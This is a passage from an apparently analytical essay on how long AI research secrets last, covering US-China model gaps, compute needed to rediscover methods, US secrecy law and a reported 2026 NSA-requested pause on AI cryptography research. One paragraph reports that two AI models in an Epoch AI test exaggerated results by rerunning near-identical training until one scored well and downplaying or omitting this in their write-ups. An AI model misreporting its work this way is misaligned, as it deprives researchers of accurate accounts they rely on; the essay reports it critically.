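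DeepSeek's own figures suggest a gap of only about two months, because the company reported a different set of tests. On a public programming test, V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a programming test that CAISI built and kept private, the models scored 44% and 78%. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or not, so the eight-month figure is more believable.

Other estimates compare different models or different skills:

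- Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* also combines many benchmarks into one scale. On that scale, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14.
- UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. UK AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute. On 70 short hacking tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it got as far as a model nearly seven months older. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months.
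- Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity at 6 to 7 months.
- UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives four to eight months for open-weight models in general, using other people's data.
- Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser.

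Some analysts compare scores instead of dates, which can make the gap look very different. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's calculation that Chinese models were 6% behind American ones in June 2026, down from 9% in May. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined Moonshot's newest model. It scored 32.2% overall, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, as Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. A follower can evidently be close behind in most skills but far behind in one that matters to the military.

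Most of the estimates given in months put the gap at four to eight, but they do not measure how long rediscovery takes. Chinese developers have far fewer chips, which delays their models even when they know the methods, while help from American work speeds them up. The essay *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates China's home-grown capabilities from those it derives from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, spying, returning researchers and the use of American models. If that help stopped, the gap would presumably grow.

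Observers disagree on how much it would grow. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports that other analysts also credit Chinese laboratories with using their limited compute more efficiently. R1 supports the analysts' view, since its developers devised its main method themselves. But R1 is only one model, and its developers published far more about it than most companies do about theirs.

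### How much compute does rediscovery take?

A rival with few chips can still rediscover a good deal. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute the original researchers needed to develop each of 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half needed no more computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Measured by total operations, about half needed fewer than the roughly 10<sup>21</sup> that OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019.

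An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and in practice might manage 40% of that. Eight of them would then need

10<sup>21</sup> ÷ (8 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4) ≈ 310,000 seconds

or less than four days. The transformer took even less. By Barnett's estimate, all the experiments in the original paper used 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, which a single H100 could repeat in little more than a day.

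Barnett concludes that export controls on chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. That conclusion may be too strong, because the estimates cover only published experiments, which are mostly the ones that worked. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) points out that past breakthroughs, including reinforcement learning for reasoning, took many intermediate results and wrong turns. The laboratory that makes a discovery has to work through those wrong turns, while a rival that knows which approach succeeded can skip many of them. Barnett's figures may therefore describe rediscovery better than the original discovery.

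The study also leaves out post-training methods, such as the one behind R1, and anything that companies have kept secret. Small experiments may not be enough to find innovations for much longer. Among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, the operations required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue until 2028, a typical innovation will need about 1,000 H100s. Large Chinese companies have that many chips, but most universities do not.

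A rival may also find the right idea and fail to see its value. Some ideas pay off much more at scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found with the transformer. Many others look good in small experiments and then disappoint in large ones, according to industry engineers cited by Scher. A laboratory with few chips cannot easily tell the two kinds apart.

The transformer was cheap to discover and already useful in small models. But DeepMind had to train more than 400 models of different sizes to find the second big advance that Gundlach and colleagues identified, the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data. Barnett counts every innovation equally. If a few large ones account for most of the progress, as Gundlach and colleagues believe, the half that were cheap to discover may account for much less than half of that progress.

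The United States has an advantage in finding ideas that need large experiments. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, it has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022, while China has received about 10%. R is therefore probably lower for these ideas than for small tricks, and stricter secrecy would gain the most time for them. But large experiments also involve more staff, so these ideas tend to have a higher L.

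### Could an AI model rediscover the secret?

If AI models could do research by themselves, a state short of researchers could set thousands of copies to work on whatever its rivals were hiding. In October 2026 Epoch AI published a direct test of this, summarised in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Epoch AI chose a post-training method that human researchers had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It asked two models that had never seen the paper describing the method, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent something as good. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time, or about sixteen days on eight chips, and no internet access.

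Neither model came close to matching the human method. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much it slowed training. The model seems to have adapted known techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well, and their write-ups either played this down or left it out. A government that relied on such models to make up for a shortage of skilled researchers would still need skilled researchers to check the models' work.

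Newer models had probably been trained on the paper, so for them the test was closer to using a stolen idea. None matched the original result. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 started to build it but stopped after several bad results. This is mildly good news for secrecy, because it suggests that a leaked idea can still be hard to use without the tacit knowledge of the people who developed it.

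Epoch AI tested only one method, but a second study supports the same conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), AI agents spent six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

AI that assists human researchers could shorten the time a secret lasts. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a November report by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. If rivals got the same help and R doubled from 1 to 2, a secret with 500 insiders would last about five months instead of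 eight.

Rivals may not get the same help from AI models. A company can use its best model internally for months before selling it, and during that time Chinese laboratories would be working with weaker ones. American companies have less of this advantage over each other because their models are closer in ability.

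## What can US law forbid researchers to publish or share?

A company can keep its own research secret, as Google DeepMind increasingly does. But the US government needs legal authority to stop researchers from publishing, and the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, limits what any law can forbid. The government wrote its existing secrecy rules for other purposes, such as protecting military plans and nuclear weapons, so they cover only some AI research.

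| Legal tool | What it covers | What triggers it | Does it reach private AI research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classification | Information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls | An authorised official classifies it | Only if the government is involved in the work |
| Atomic Energy Act | The design of nuclear weapons, and the production and use of nuclear material | Nothing: the information is secret as soon as it exists | Only if a paper or a model contains nuclear secrets |
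| Invention Secrecy Act | Inventions described in patent applications | A defence agency objects to disclosure | Only if the inventor applies for a patent |
| Export controls | Listed goods, software and technology, and some uses and customers | Someone sends a controlled item abroad or shares it with a foreigner | Yes, until someone publishes it |

### Classified and born secret

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, lets authorised officials classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. They can't classify an alarming preprint from a private laboratory, because the government neither produced the work nor controls it. But the government can pay for research on condition that the staff keep it secret. The Supreme Court enforced such a promise in 1980, when it made a former CIA officer, Frank Snepp, hand over the profits of a book he had published without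 the agency's review. A government AI project could therefore bind its own staff to secrecy fairly easily.

The rule for information about nuclear weapons is much stricter. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI "Born Secret"?* that information normally starts out open and becomes classified only when the government acts. Under the Atomic Energy Act, "restricted data" about nuclear weapons is classified from the moment it exists, even if a student works it out in a library. Lawyers call such information "born secret." Anyone who passes it on with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States can go to prison, and the Attorney General can ask a court to stop anyone about to do so.

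The government has rarely applied the rule to private work. The Federation of American Scientists reported that SILEX, a laser process for enriching uranium, was the only privately generated technology the government had classified under the act. It then corrected the report after an official remembered a second technology, which also used lasers.

Zhang and Henderson think the act already applies to some AI models. If a chatbot explains how to build a nuclear weapon, its developer may have communicated restricted data, even if the model pieced the answer together from public sources. The developer of a closed model can filter its answers, but an open-weight model's weights might be born secret if users could extract the design from them. Developers who have publicly warned that their models might help with nuclear weapons would find it harder to deny that they had reason to expect harm.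 No court has tested this reading of the act, and under it the act would protect only the bomb design, not the methods used to train the model.

### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gives the government its broadest power over private inventions. The patent office shows defence agencies any application whose publication might harm national security, and if an agency objects, the office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The inventor gets no patent while the order lasts and may not publish or discuss the invention without permission. Each order runs for up to a year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who disobeys can go to prison for up to two years, and one who complies can claim compensation. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s.

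In April 1978 the NSA had the patent office issue a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The university protested publicly, and the government lifted the order within two months.

An AI researcher can avoid the Invention Secrecy Act by not applying for a patent, as companies that rely on trade secrecy do anyway. US law also lets an inventor publish first and apply up to a year later, when a secrecy order is useless because the invention is already public.

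### When a conversation counts as an export

Export controls affect the daily work of AI laboratories more than the other tools do. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. If someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, BIS treats this as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export. For example, if an engineer in California explains a controlled technique to an Indian colleague in the same office, this counts as an export to India, and the company may need a licence. The rule does not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents, according to BIS's *Deemed exports* guidance.

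The rule could badly disrupt a laboratory. *Under the Radar* (2026), by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration, estimates that over half of researchers at top AI companies are foreign nationals. Those with permanent residence would be exempt.

Most AI research needs no export licence, because a company usually needs one only for technology on the Commerce Department's control list. The Biden administration wrote a rule that would have added some model weights to the list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. The department can also require a licence for a particular export by sending a company a private letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department has often used such letters to stop sales of chip-making equipment to specific Chinese customers.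 In June 2026 the department sent Anthropic a far broader letter that barred all foreign nationals from two models.

That letter raised the question of whether a customer who uses a model has received an export. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, doubts that the customer has. A user sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or the code. BIS has said that merely having potential access to technology does not count as a release. It also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the deemed-export rule, although a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The government could reply that distillation makes access equivalent to a release, but that argument is fairly weak because distillation does not reveal the developer's methods. Access is much more clearly a release when employees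 can read the weights or the training code.

### What researchers may share freely

The export rules have two large exemptions. The first, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, covers anything unclassified that is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on an open website or presenting it at an open conference is enough. Researchers may also send a manuscript to foreign co-authors or reviewers if they intend to publish it.

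The other exemption is for fundamental research, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule defines as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and share widely. The researchers must not have accepted, for commercial or security reasons, any restrictions on sharing the results. A sponsor may still check a paper to protect its own patents or confidential information. According to the University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs*, companies as well as universities can use this exemption, whereas the separate rules on arms exports limit theirs to American universities.

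Both exemptions stop applying when a company decides to keep its results secret. Suppose BIS put a training method on its list. A laboratory that planned to publish the method could discuss it with every foreign employee, while a laboratory that kept it as a trade secret would need licences to do the same. The second laboratory could end the need for licences by posting the method online. Export controls can therefore help a company keep a secret it already wants to keep, but they do little to stop a company or a professor who wants to publish.

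The definition of fundamental research goes back to National Security Decision Directive 189, according to staff guidance from Berkeley Lab, a government research laboratory. President Reagan issued the directive in September 1985, after officials who feared Soviet spying had pressed universities and conferences for several years to hold papers back. It says that the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. It also says that the government should classify research it pays for if it needs to control it, and otherwise impose no restrictions beyond those already in law.

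NSDD-189 has lasted four decades, but it is only a policy, so a president could revoke it and Congress can override it by passing a law. It also concerns federally funded research, whereas companies pay for most frontier AI research themselves.

### The hydrogen bomb article

None of these tools gives the government a clear power to stop a private AI researcher from publishing. If Congress created one, courts would probably treat its use as a prior restraint, a government order that forbids publication in advance. Judges presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court allowed rare exceptions, such as orders against publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two justices wrote that the government would have to show that publication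 "will surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

The government met that standard once, in one judge's opinion. In 1979 the magazine The Progressive planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had interviewed scientists and officials and used no classified documents. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act. It conceded that some of the information was already public, but argued that nobody had put those ideas together in print before.

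In March 1979, Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin barred *The Progressive* from publishing its article on the hydrogen bomb (*United States v. Progressive, Inc.*). He accepted that nobody could build a bomb from the article without a large industry and many skilled people, but thought it might let a medium-sized country "move faster" by steering it away from dead ends. As an example, he cited French physicists of the late 1930s who left an important part of the chain reaction out of their equations, an error that went unnoticed for about a year.

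Warren saw three differences between the article and the Pentagon Papers. The Papers were historical documents, the government had not shown that they would do more than embarrass it, and no specific law prohibited their publication. He also reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom but could be corrected later, whereas wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war. By this reasoning, a large enough danger would justify censorship even if it were unlikely. The decision therefore appeals to people who fear an AI catastrophe and worries defenders of free speech.

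The ban lasted about six months. In September a Madison newspaper, the Press Connection, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher who had pieced together much the same information. The government dropped the case, and on 1 October the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit (1979) dismissed the appeal without deciding who was right. The magazine printed Morland's article in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. No higher court has ruled on whether the government may treat a private person's own work as born secret, and Warren's decision does not bind other judges.

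### The cryptographer's source code

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish a paper about it along with the source code. US arms export rules required him to submit his ideas for review, register as an arms dealer and get a licence, according to *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* from EFF, the digital-rights group that backed his lawsuit.

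Bernstein won in the trial court, and in May 1999 a panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit (1999) agreed with him, two to one. The majority reasoned that source code is a form of speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. It held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint because it gave officials unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a decision and did not let applicants appeal to a judge.

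In September 1999 the full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion in Bernstein's favor (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). Before the court could rehear it, the government loosened the rules so that people could post open-source encryption after notifying the government. The court sent the case back to the trial judge in April 2000, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, and the case ended in 2003 without a ruling on whether the new rules were constitutional.

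In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that judges should consider what the code can do. In 2001, a third appeals court upheld an order barring a website from posting a program that unlocks DVDs. A researcher who publishes code therefore has some protection, but less than one who publishes an essay about it.

### Should AI research be born secret?

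In 2025 Mark and Scher examined how Congress could classify AI research on the model of the Atomic Energy Act. They argue that a dangerous method, once published, is as hard to take back as a bomb design. The nuclear law also shows that the United States can impose secrecy on universities and companies as well as on its own laboratories. Under their scheme, an agency would decide which kinds of AI research were too sensitive to publish, and researchers would have to wait for it to declassify their results before publishing them.

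They think only Congress could set this up. The Supreme Court now requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance, and no existing law gives any agency this power over AI. A new agency would also be slow. Under the usual procedure, a White House office can take 90 days to review a draft rule, the public often gets 60 days to comment, and the final review can take another 90. These steps alone can take 240 days, about as long as the gap CAISI measured between the best American and Chinese models. Congress would have to exempt the agency from most of these steps.

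The First Amendment is a bigger obstacle. Mark and Scher expect judges to treat the algorithms that developers write and discuss as speech, and a ban on publishing them as a prior restraint. The government would need strong evidence of harm to defend the ban. Harm would be harder to show than in the *Progressive* case, where everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. A new training method usually makes a model somewhat cheaper or better at everything, and any disaster would come later and depend on how other people used the model. Warren was willing to count a faster foreign weapons programme as harm, which would help the government, but few judges would call an insight that saves a rival a few months "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

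Mark and Scher think weights are easier to restrict, because developers do not use them to explain ideas to each other. They compare weights to object code, which they believe the *Bernstein* panel refused to protect, but the panel left that question open. Their conclusion is still plausible, since judges have often allowed limits on software because of what it does. In 2008, for example, a court rejected the free-speech defence of an engineer accused of illegally exporting software that simulates a nuclear reactor.

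Congress would also have trouble defining the forbidden subject. Warren did not find the Atomic Energy Act too vague, because an article on how a hydrogen bomb works was plainly about the design of atomic weapons. There is no comparable phrase for AI. A ban on methods that "materially improve" AI systems, which is how RAND defines an insight, could cover thousands of papers a year, including work on medical scans. A list of specific techniques would be clearer but would miss whatever researchers invented next. A censor would have had little reason to stop the paper that introduced the transformer, because it tested the design mainly on translation.

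Foreign researchers would be free to ignore the law. DeepSeek published its formula for comparing solutions in February 2024, and no American statute could have prevented that. If American researchers had found the formula first and the law had made it born secret, they would have had to stay silent until an official declassified the formula, even after DeepSeek's paper came out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States alone stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A publication ban would set the United States back less than a complete stop, because American laboratories could keep working, but it would not keep Chinese laboratories from publishing.

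The SILEX process is a partial exception. An Australian company developed it, and the US government could control the process only because it had made an agreement with Australia. China is unlikely to help the United States stay ahead of it, although the two governments might agree to restrict research they both fear.

Those who favour classification reply that a narrow law could survive. Mark and Scher point out that the Supreme Court requires a restriction to be narrowly tailored, not perfectly tailored. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court let the government forbid Americans to teach peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. But Mark and Scher use that case mainly to defend licensing for model releases, and a ban on publishing research would face a harder test.

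A narrow law has the best chance of being upheld when the harm is specific and the work is not yet public. Instructions for making a biological weapon would qualify, and so might a practical method of breaking encryption that banks still use. A judge could see who would be harmed in either case, and the need to keep the code-breaking method secret would end once the banks had replaced the encryption. Constantin's *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (2026) reported that in December 2026 the NSA was considering security clearances for AI research on cryptography and a first look at the findings. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) called the agency's legal authority unclear. It is much harder to see how a law could cover the general methods that make models more capable, which are what a state would most want to keep from its rivals.

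## What is the United States holding back in 2026?

In 2026 the US government tried to hold back some AI research, apparently mainly by asking companies to stop it. From the summer onwards, American AI companies warned officials that their models were making fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. By the end of November, three of them had reportedly stopped that work at the NSA's request. This is the closest public case to a state keeping a frontier laboratory's research from its rivals, although the secret is a result that AI models helped to find and would not help a rival build better AI.

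Much of the internet's security still depends on public-key methods like those that Cocks, Diffie and Hellman found in the 1970s. A powerful enough quantum computer could solve the mathematical problems that keep these methods secure, so NIST, the US standards institute, has approved "post-quantum" replacements. Several of these are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

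### What the companies confirm

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so anyone could have found them. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

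The companies promptly told the US government about the findings and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are withholding their methods, the exact dates of discovery and the names of the affected algorithms. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models, including those that only their own staff can use, from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used ciphers.

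The statement contains nothing about a pause in research. What the public knows about that comes from journalists and their unnamed sources.

### What anonymous sources add

VandeHei (2026) traces the affair to private conversations that began in the summer, in the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration then asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work.

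Reuters gave more detail on 6 December, in a story that appeared in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two people told the news agency that all three companies had paused their AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. They also described rules that the NSA was considering and had already shown to the companies:

- People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work.
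- The NSA would get a first look at any significant finding in AI-backed code-breaking.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in ciphers.

Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them.

The New York Times had reported a narrower request three days earlier. Its sources said the NSA also wanted any further research confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). This resembles Aschenbrenner's idea of keeping a technique among a few dozen people, and it would let some of the work continue.

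| Date in 2026 | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| From summer | The companies warn officials about their progress | Axios; the companies confirm that they reported weaknesses, but give no date |
| October | Anthropic pauses its cryptography research | One unnamed source, to Reuters |
| November | Google's cryptography research comes to a standstill | Two unnamed sources, to Reuters |
| 30 November | The Information, a technology news site, reports a recent pause at OpenAI | The Information; Reuters' two sources also describe a pause there |
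| 2 December | The NSA urges a faster move to post-quantum cryptography | The NSA |
| 3 December | The New York Times reports that the NSA asked for the pauses | Unnamed sources |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI publish their joint statement | The two companies |
| 6 December | Reuters reports the possible rules, and Axios the months of secret talks | Unnamed sources |
| 8 December | The NSA denies that it is slowing technology down | The NSA |

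Four news organisations reported pauses within a week, although some may have relied on the same sources. Their reports differ slightly, as VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied. The pauses probably happened, since neither the companies nor the NSA has denied them. The October date is less certain because it depends on one person's account.

In a carefully worded denial, the NSA told Axios that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). It said that foreign intelligence services were targeting AI companies' "models, research, and people", and that it was working with the companies to defend against that threat while also advancing research that improves national security. The NSA said this would let the companies develop their technology "at full speed with confidence".

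DiMolfetta's *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (2026) points out that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. The NSA also did not immediately reply when Reuters asked for further comment, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). The denial and the reports of a pause can both be true, because cryptography is a small part of what an AI laboratory does and the NSA could have stopped that research without slowing AI in general.

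### How the secret came out

VandeHei writes that the secret held for months. If the conversations began between June and August, it lasted three to six months before the press reported a pause. That is a fairly long time for a secret known to staff at three companies and at least two government bodies.

The existence of the work has leaked, but the public record doesn't show that anyone outside the companies and the government has learned which algorithms are weak or how the models found the weaknesses. One would expect this, because more people knew about the pause than understood the mathematics.

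The government disclosed part of the secret. On 2 December, the NSA told the operators of national security systems, the government's most sensitive networks, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Its notice mentioned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", according to *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026). *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the operators already faced a deadline of 1 January and that officials saw no immediate threat. *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a separate joint statement denying an "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography.

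Rivals could also learn where to look from the notice and the statements after it. The advice to adopt the new methods implies that the weakness is in the old ones. The companies said that the problem was mathematical, which rules out programming errors, and that it had nothing to do with Anthropic's published papers on lattices. Faisal adds that nobody had broken RSA-2048, a widely used version of RSA, despite online rumours that Anthropic might have. Perhaps the most useful clue was that AI models had found the weaknesses, because rivals then knew which tool to use. OpenAI's announcement of o1 had helped its competitors in a similar way.

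The NSA could hardly have avoided this, because companies will not replace their encryption years ahead of schedule without a convincing reason, and any such reason reveals something. The alternative was to keep quiet and leave the weak ciphers in use, assuming no other country would find the flaws.

A new cipher also cannot protect messages that an enemy has already copied. Lotz notes that the NSA's warning mentioned adversaries who are preparing to decrypt protected information once the technology allows it. Suppose an organisation replaces its ciphers after m years and its messages must stay confidential for s years. The last message it sends under the old cipher is safe only if the attack stays out of enemy hands for

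m + s years

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to new ciphers in the first half of 2027, so m is about half a year. If some of their messages stay sensitive for ten years, the attack has to stay secret for ten and a half. Of the three cryptographic secrets from the 1970s that outsiders rediscovered, only differential cryptanalysis stayed secret that long. Secrecy can therefore allow time for the move, but it probably cannot protect old messages for ten years.

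### What two separate discoveries imply

Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses within "recent months", which suggests that any laboratory with equally good models could do the same. Outsiders cannot estimate how quickly without the exact dates. If each laboratory finds a given weakness at a constant rate of r a year, the second discovery comes on average 1/r years after the first, so a gap of three months would suggest a rate of about 4 a year. This estimate would be rough, because one gap is very little evidence, and the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

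Chinese laboratories have weaker models, so they may be able to start rediscovering the weaknesses only when their models are as good as the ones that found them. If the American discoveries date from the summer and China is eight months behind, as CAISI estimated in the spring, its models would reach that level between February and April 2027. The companies should have finished or nearly finished their own move to new ciphers by then, but many other organisations will take longer. China may need more time, because CAISI measured the gap to released models and the companies used unreleased ones. It may also need less, because it now knows what to try.

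The companies have not said whether they found the same weaknesses. If one laboratory finds a weaknesses and the other finds b, with c in common, a standard estimate of the total number is

a × b ÷ c

For instance, if each found four weaknesses and they had two in common, the estimate would be eight in all, with two still unknown. If they had only one in common, the estimate would be sixteen, with nine unknown. The formula assumes that every weakness is equally easy to find, which is unlikely, so the true number would tend to be higher.

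Only someone who has seen both companies' findings can make this comparison. A company that sees only its own cannot tell whether it has found most of the weaknesses or only a few. The NSA is the obvious candidate to make the comparison, which is an argument for giving it a first look.

VandeHei's account suggests that the companies would need a lot more compute to turn their progress into a working attack. If so, compute plays a role something like plutonium's in building the bomb, and a thief who stole the notes would still have a lot left to do. But the comparison holds only if carrying out the attack takes a lot of compute. If the research needs the compute and the finished attack needs little, someone who stole the finished method could do without the compute used to develop it. It is unclear from the public accounts which of these is true.

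### Who should decide?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast on 6 December that code-breaking research was a "huge national security issue" and that the government was right to take charge of deciding "who sees what when". He described encryption as something of a special case, so he was not offering the government the same control over OpenAI's other research.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign AI companies could freely do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. He is very likely right over a decade, given how GCHQ lost its monopoly on public-key encryption. But secrecy may still be useful for a year or two, since the NSA needs only enough time for the most important systems to change their ciphers.

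Castro (2026) objects for a different reason in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, an article from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. Castro argues that American consumers, businesses and the government will be more exposed to attack if researchers may not look for weaknesses. Cryptographers trust a cipher because many people have tried to break it and failed. Anthropic and OpenAI made the same point in their statement and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

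OpenAI has therefore endorsed Goldwasser's view while its chief executive defends the government's. These positions are compatible if the government decides who may see a finding but lets the research continue. The small team that the New York Times described would nearly meet that condition, but a complete halt would not.

One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, Anthropic would have lost about two-thirds of its lead, or about a quarter using CAISI's eight-month figure for the lead. Both calculations probably exaggerate the loss, because Anthropic kept improving its models and can resume its cryptography research with better ones than it had in October.

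How much the pause harms defenders depends on which ciphers the companies have stopped studying. Further work on the old ones has limited value because organisations should be replacing them anyway. But Castro notes that Anthropic's papers on lattices raised questions about the safety margins of some candidate post-quantum methods. If the pause covers all cryptography, it has interrupted the testing of the replacements just as the NSA is urging everyone to install them quickly. A pause that covered only attacks on the old ciphers would do much less harm.

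Clearances would also shut out the companies' foreign experts, unless the government granted them exemptions. One source told Reuters that some non-American cryptographers could have their own work classified and lose the right to read it. The government has often required clearances from companies that work for it, but rarely for theoretical science. According to Reuters, such a rule would be the strictest American limit on cryptography since the export controls of the 1990s.

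The NSA protects American codes and also breaks foreign ones, so if it learns of a new weakness first, it could be tempted to exploit the weakness before telling the people who need to fix it. Castro recalls that documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed the NSA had secretly tried to weaken cryptographic protections, partly by influencing a NIST standard for generating keys. NIST later withdrew the algorithm. This time the agency seems to have behaved better. VandeHei reports that it warned the public sooner than the companies had expected.

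So far the government appears to have relied on requests, which spares it the difficulty of finding a law that covers private research. Companies that have agreed to a pause are unlikely to challenge it in court as a prior restraint. But a request works only on companies willing to agree, and the NSA can't make such a request to a laboratory in China.

### The classified benchmark

The government had already claimed a right to keep some knowledge about AI models secret. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that told several agencies to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the hacking abilities of advanced models, according to the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office. The order also told the agencies to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides when it is appropriate to share the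 assessments with AI developers and researchers.

This part of the order restricts knowledge about what a model can do. It doesn't cover the methods developers use to build models or stop anyone from using them. There are reasonable grounds for keeping such tests private, because developers can train a model on questions they have seen, and the results would show a rival how far ahead the best American models are.

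But a tester can keep questions private without classifying them, as CAISI did with its own programming test. Classification goes further, since only people with a clearance may see the material and leaking it can be a crime. It can also keep results from the developer who needs them. If the test shows that a model can break into a power company's network, the developer cannot fix that unless somebody tells it, and under the order the NSA's director decides whether to do so. The letter from Senator Budd's office argues for openness on the grounds that published findings help later researchers.

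### A review that nobody has published

The NSA also examines models before their release, under an officially voluntary testing programme. In August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). He did not name the companies taking part.

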